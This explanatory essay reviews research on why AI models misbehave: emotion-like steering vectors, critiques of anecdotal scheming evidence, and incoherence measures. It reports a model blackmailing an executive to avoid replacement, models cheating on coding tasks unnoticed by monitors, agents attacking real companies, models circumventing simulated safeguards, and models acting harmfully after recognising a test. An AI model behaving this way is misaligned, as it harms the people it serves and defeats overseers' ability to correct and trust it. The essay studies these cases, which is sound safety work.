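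In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues chose 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each. They fed the stories back in, recorded the model's internal activity, and averaged it for each emotion. From each of these averages they subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of one emotion, such as desperation. They could then add or subtract that pattern in the model's activity while it was working, a technique known as steering.

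The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the researchers raised the dose in the message to dangerous levels and kept the rest of the text the same.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an experiment in which an early version of Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learned that an executive was about to replace it with another system and that he was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of cases, though the released version rarely does. Strengthening the desperation pattern raised the rate, and strengthening calm lowered it. Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior* gives the rates as 72% with added desperation and zero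 with added calm.

A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Ward's test would treat these cases differently, because blackmail is a means of avoiding replacement and would serve no purpose if the model's position were secure. Telling everyone gains the model nothing, so it looks more like spite. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also increased blackmail, which suggests that some emotional patterns can restrain harm as well as encourage it.

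The same team gave the model programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. Desperation grew after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had worked. Over the range of steering the team tried, the cheating rate ranged from about 5% to about 70%. When the researchers reduced calm, the model's writing became frantic, with outbursts in capital letters. But when they increased desperation, it sometimes cheated just as readily while its reasoning read as composed and methodical. A monitor looking for emotional language would therefore miss some of these cases.

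The patterns also affected the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and used the choices to rate each activity, much as chess players are rated from their games. Adding a "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding a "hostile" one lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with the "blissful" pattern and 15% with the "hostile" one.

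The researchers changed the pattern and the behaviour changed with it, so the findings are causal, but they don't establish that the model feels desperate. A pattern can push a system towards the behaviour of a desperate person without the system experiencing anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues, who call the phenomenon "functional emotions", don't claim that the model has such experiences. They also found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The patterns mainly tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the current passage, and could represent a fictional character's emotion at one moment and the assistant's at the next. The model can recover an earlier mood from the preceding text, but this is different from holding a grudge for years. Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, considers it debatable whether such computations can teach us anything about those in biological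 brains.

The irrigation program had no emotion-like states to change, but adding calm to the language model made it less likely to blackmail or cheat. Such states can therefore be among the causes of harm in systems trained on human writing.

### The warning from ape research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Trainers reported conversations with chimpanzees that had learned signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences, but after studying films of Nim, he concluded that the chimpanzee was largely responding to his trainers' prompts. Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers risk similar mistakes when they rely on anecdotes, use words such as "scheming" without a clear theory of what those words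 mean, and leave out control conditions.

This criticism applies more to some of the 2026 evidence than to the rest. An agent's written remark that its peers were hacking too is an anecdote. Another AI model's classification of 100 such records is only a description, with no comparison group of agents that knew how the scorer worked. Anthropic's reruns and steering experiments do have comparisons, so the criticism applies much less to them.

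The warning about motive does not make the harm less real. Terrace's films gave people reason to doubt that the chimpanzee Nim understood grammar, but establishing that a model entered a company's servers does not require a theory of its mind. Caution also does not always favour the more innocent explanation. In July, Anthropic accepted its models' statements, which made the models look more innocent than they did after closer study.

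### Failures without a consistent aim

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, question whether misbehaving models are pursuing any goal at all. A model might make the same wrong choice every time, which would suggest a wrong goal, or a different mistake each time, which would suggest confusion. They measure this by running a model repeatedly on the same task and dividing its error into two parts:

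error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct result, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose the right amount of water for the town is 20 units a day. The table shows three programs, with error measured as the average squared distance from 20.

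| What the town receives | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units every day | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 0 or 20 units, at random | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 0 or 40 units, at random | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |

A program that always sends a town no water looks as if it has the wrong goal. If it instead picks at random between 0 and 40 units each day when the town needs 20, it sends the right amount on average, but the town still has no water on half the days. Incoherent failures can be just as large as consistent ones, though a program that fails incoherently is less likely to keep getting around people's attempts to stop it.

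Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. When asked repeatedly about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time. In one family of models, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

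The 2026 incidents fit this account only in part, though it is a useful corrective to the habit of finding a plan behind every failure. Claude Opus 4.7 took the same test four times and attacked the same real company each time, which looks like bias, or consistent error. The internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of cases, so stopping was the exception. The agents in Anthropic's incidents also worked on one problem for 10 to 34 hours, which is more persistence than the tests of 2025 models might have led people to expect.

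The measure is also limited because bias only has a meaning relative to a correct answer, and many real tasks do not have one. An agent could vary its methods a great deal while pursuing the same end, and it would look incoherent to someone who recorded only the methods.

### Telling the explanations apart

A model with the wrong goal, one acting out a character and one that is merely incoherent can all do the same thing in one situation, but they should respond differently when somebody changes that situation.

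| Change | Wrong goal | Acted-out character | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the task many times | Much the same harm each time | Much the same harm while the context suggests the same character | Results vary widely |
| Provide a harmless way to reach the goal | The harm mostly stops | The harm continues if it suits the character | No consistent change |
| Block the harmful route | The model looks for another | The response depends on the character | The model rarely persists |
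| Change the role or the story but not the goal | Little change | Large change | No consistent change |
| Combine the answers from many runs | Little improvement | Little improvement | Fewer errors |

Mythos 5 behaved in some ways like a model with a wrong goal. When researchers simulated a safeguard that blocked its actions, it often tried to get around it, usually in simple ways. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking its real target when blocked, which better fits a mistaken belief that the attack was allowed. The behavior of the models trained on insecure code depended greatly on the story around the code, as a learned character's would. These explanations can be true together, since a villainous character might pursue a goal very coherently.

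These explanations call for different remedies. If the town's program has a wrong goal, its engineers need to change the objective. If a language model controls the gates and has adopted a villainous role, the engineers need to change its training or remove whatever prompts the role. If the model behaves incoherently, they could run it several times and open the gates only when the results agree. This would not help against a consistent wrong goal, because every run would produce the same decision to drain the river.

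All such tests become less reliable if a model suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulated hacking tests, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but only after stating that their surroundings were fake. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would have done in a real system.

The most informative experiment on the Hugging Face attack would be to tell the agents at the start how OpenAI scored their answers. Agents that wanted only a passing mark should then submit their answers without attacking Hugging Face. But the investigators had no access to the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, so they had to infer its motives from what it had written at the time.
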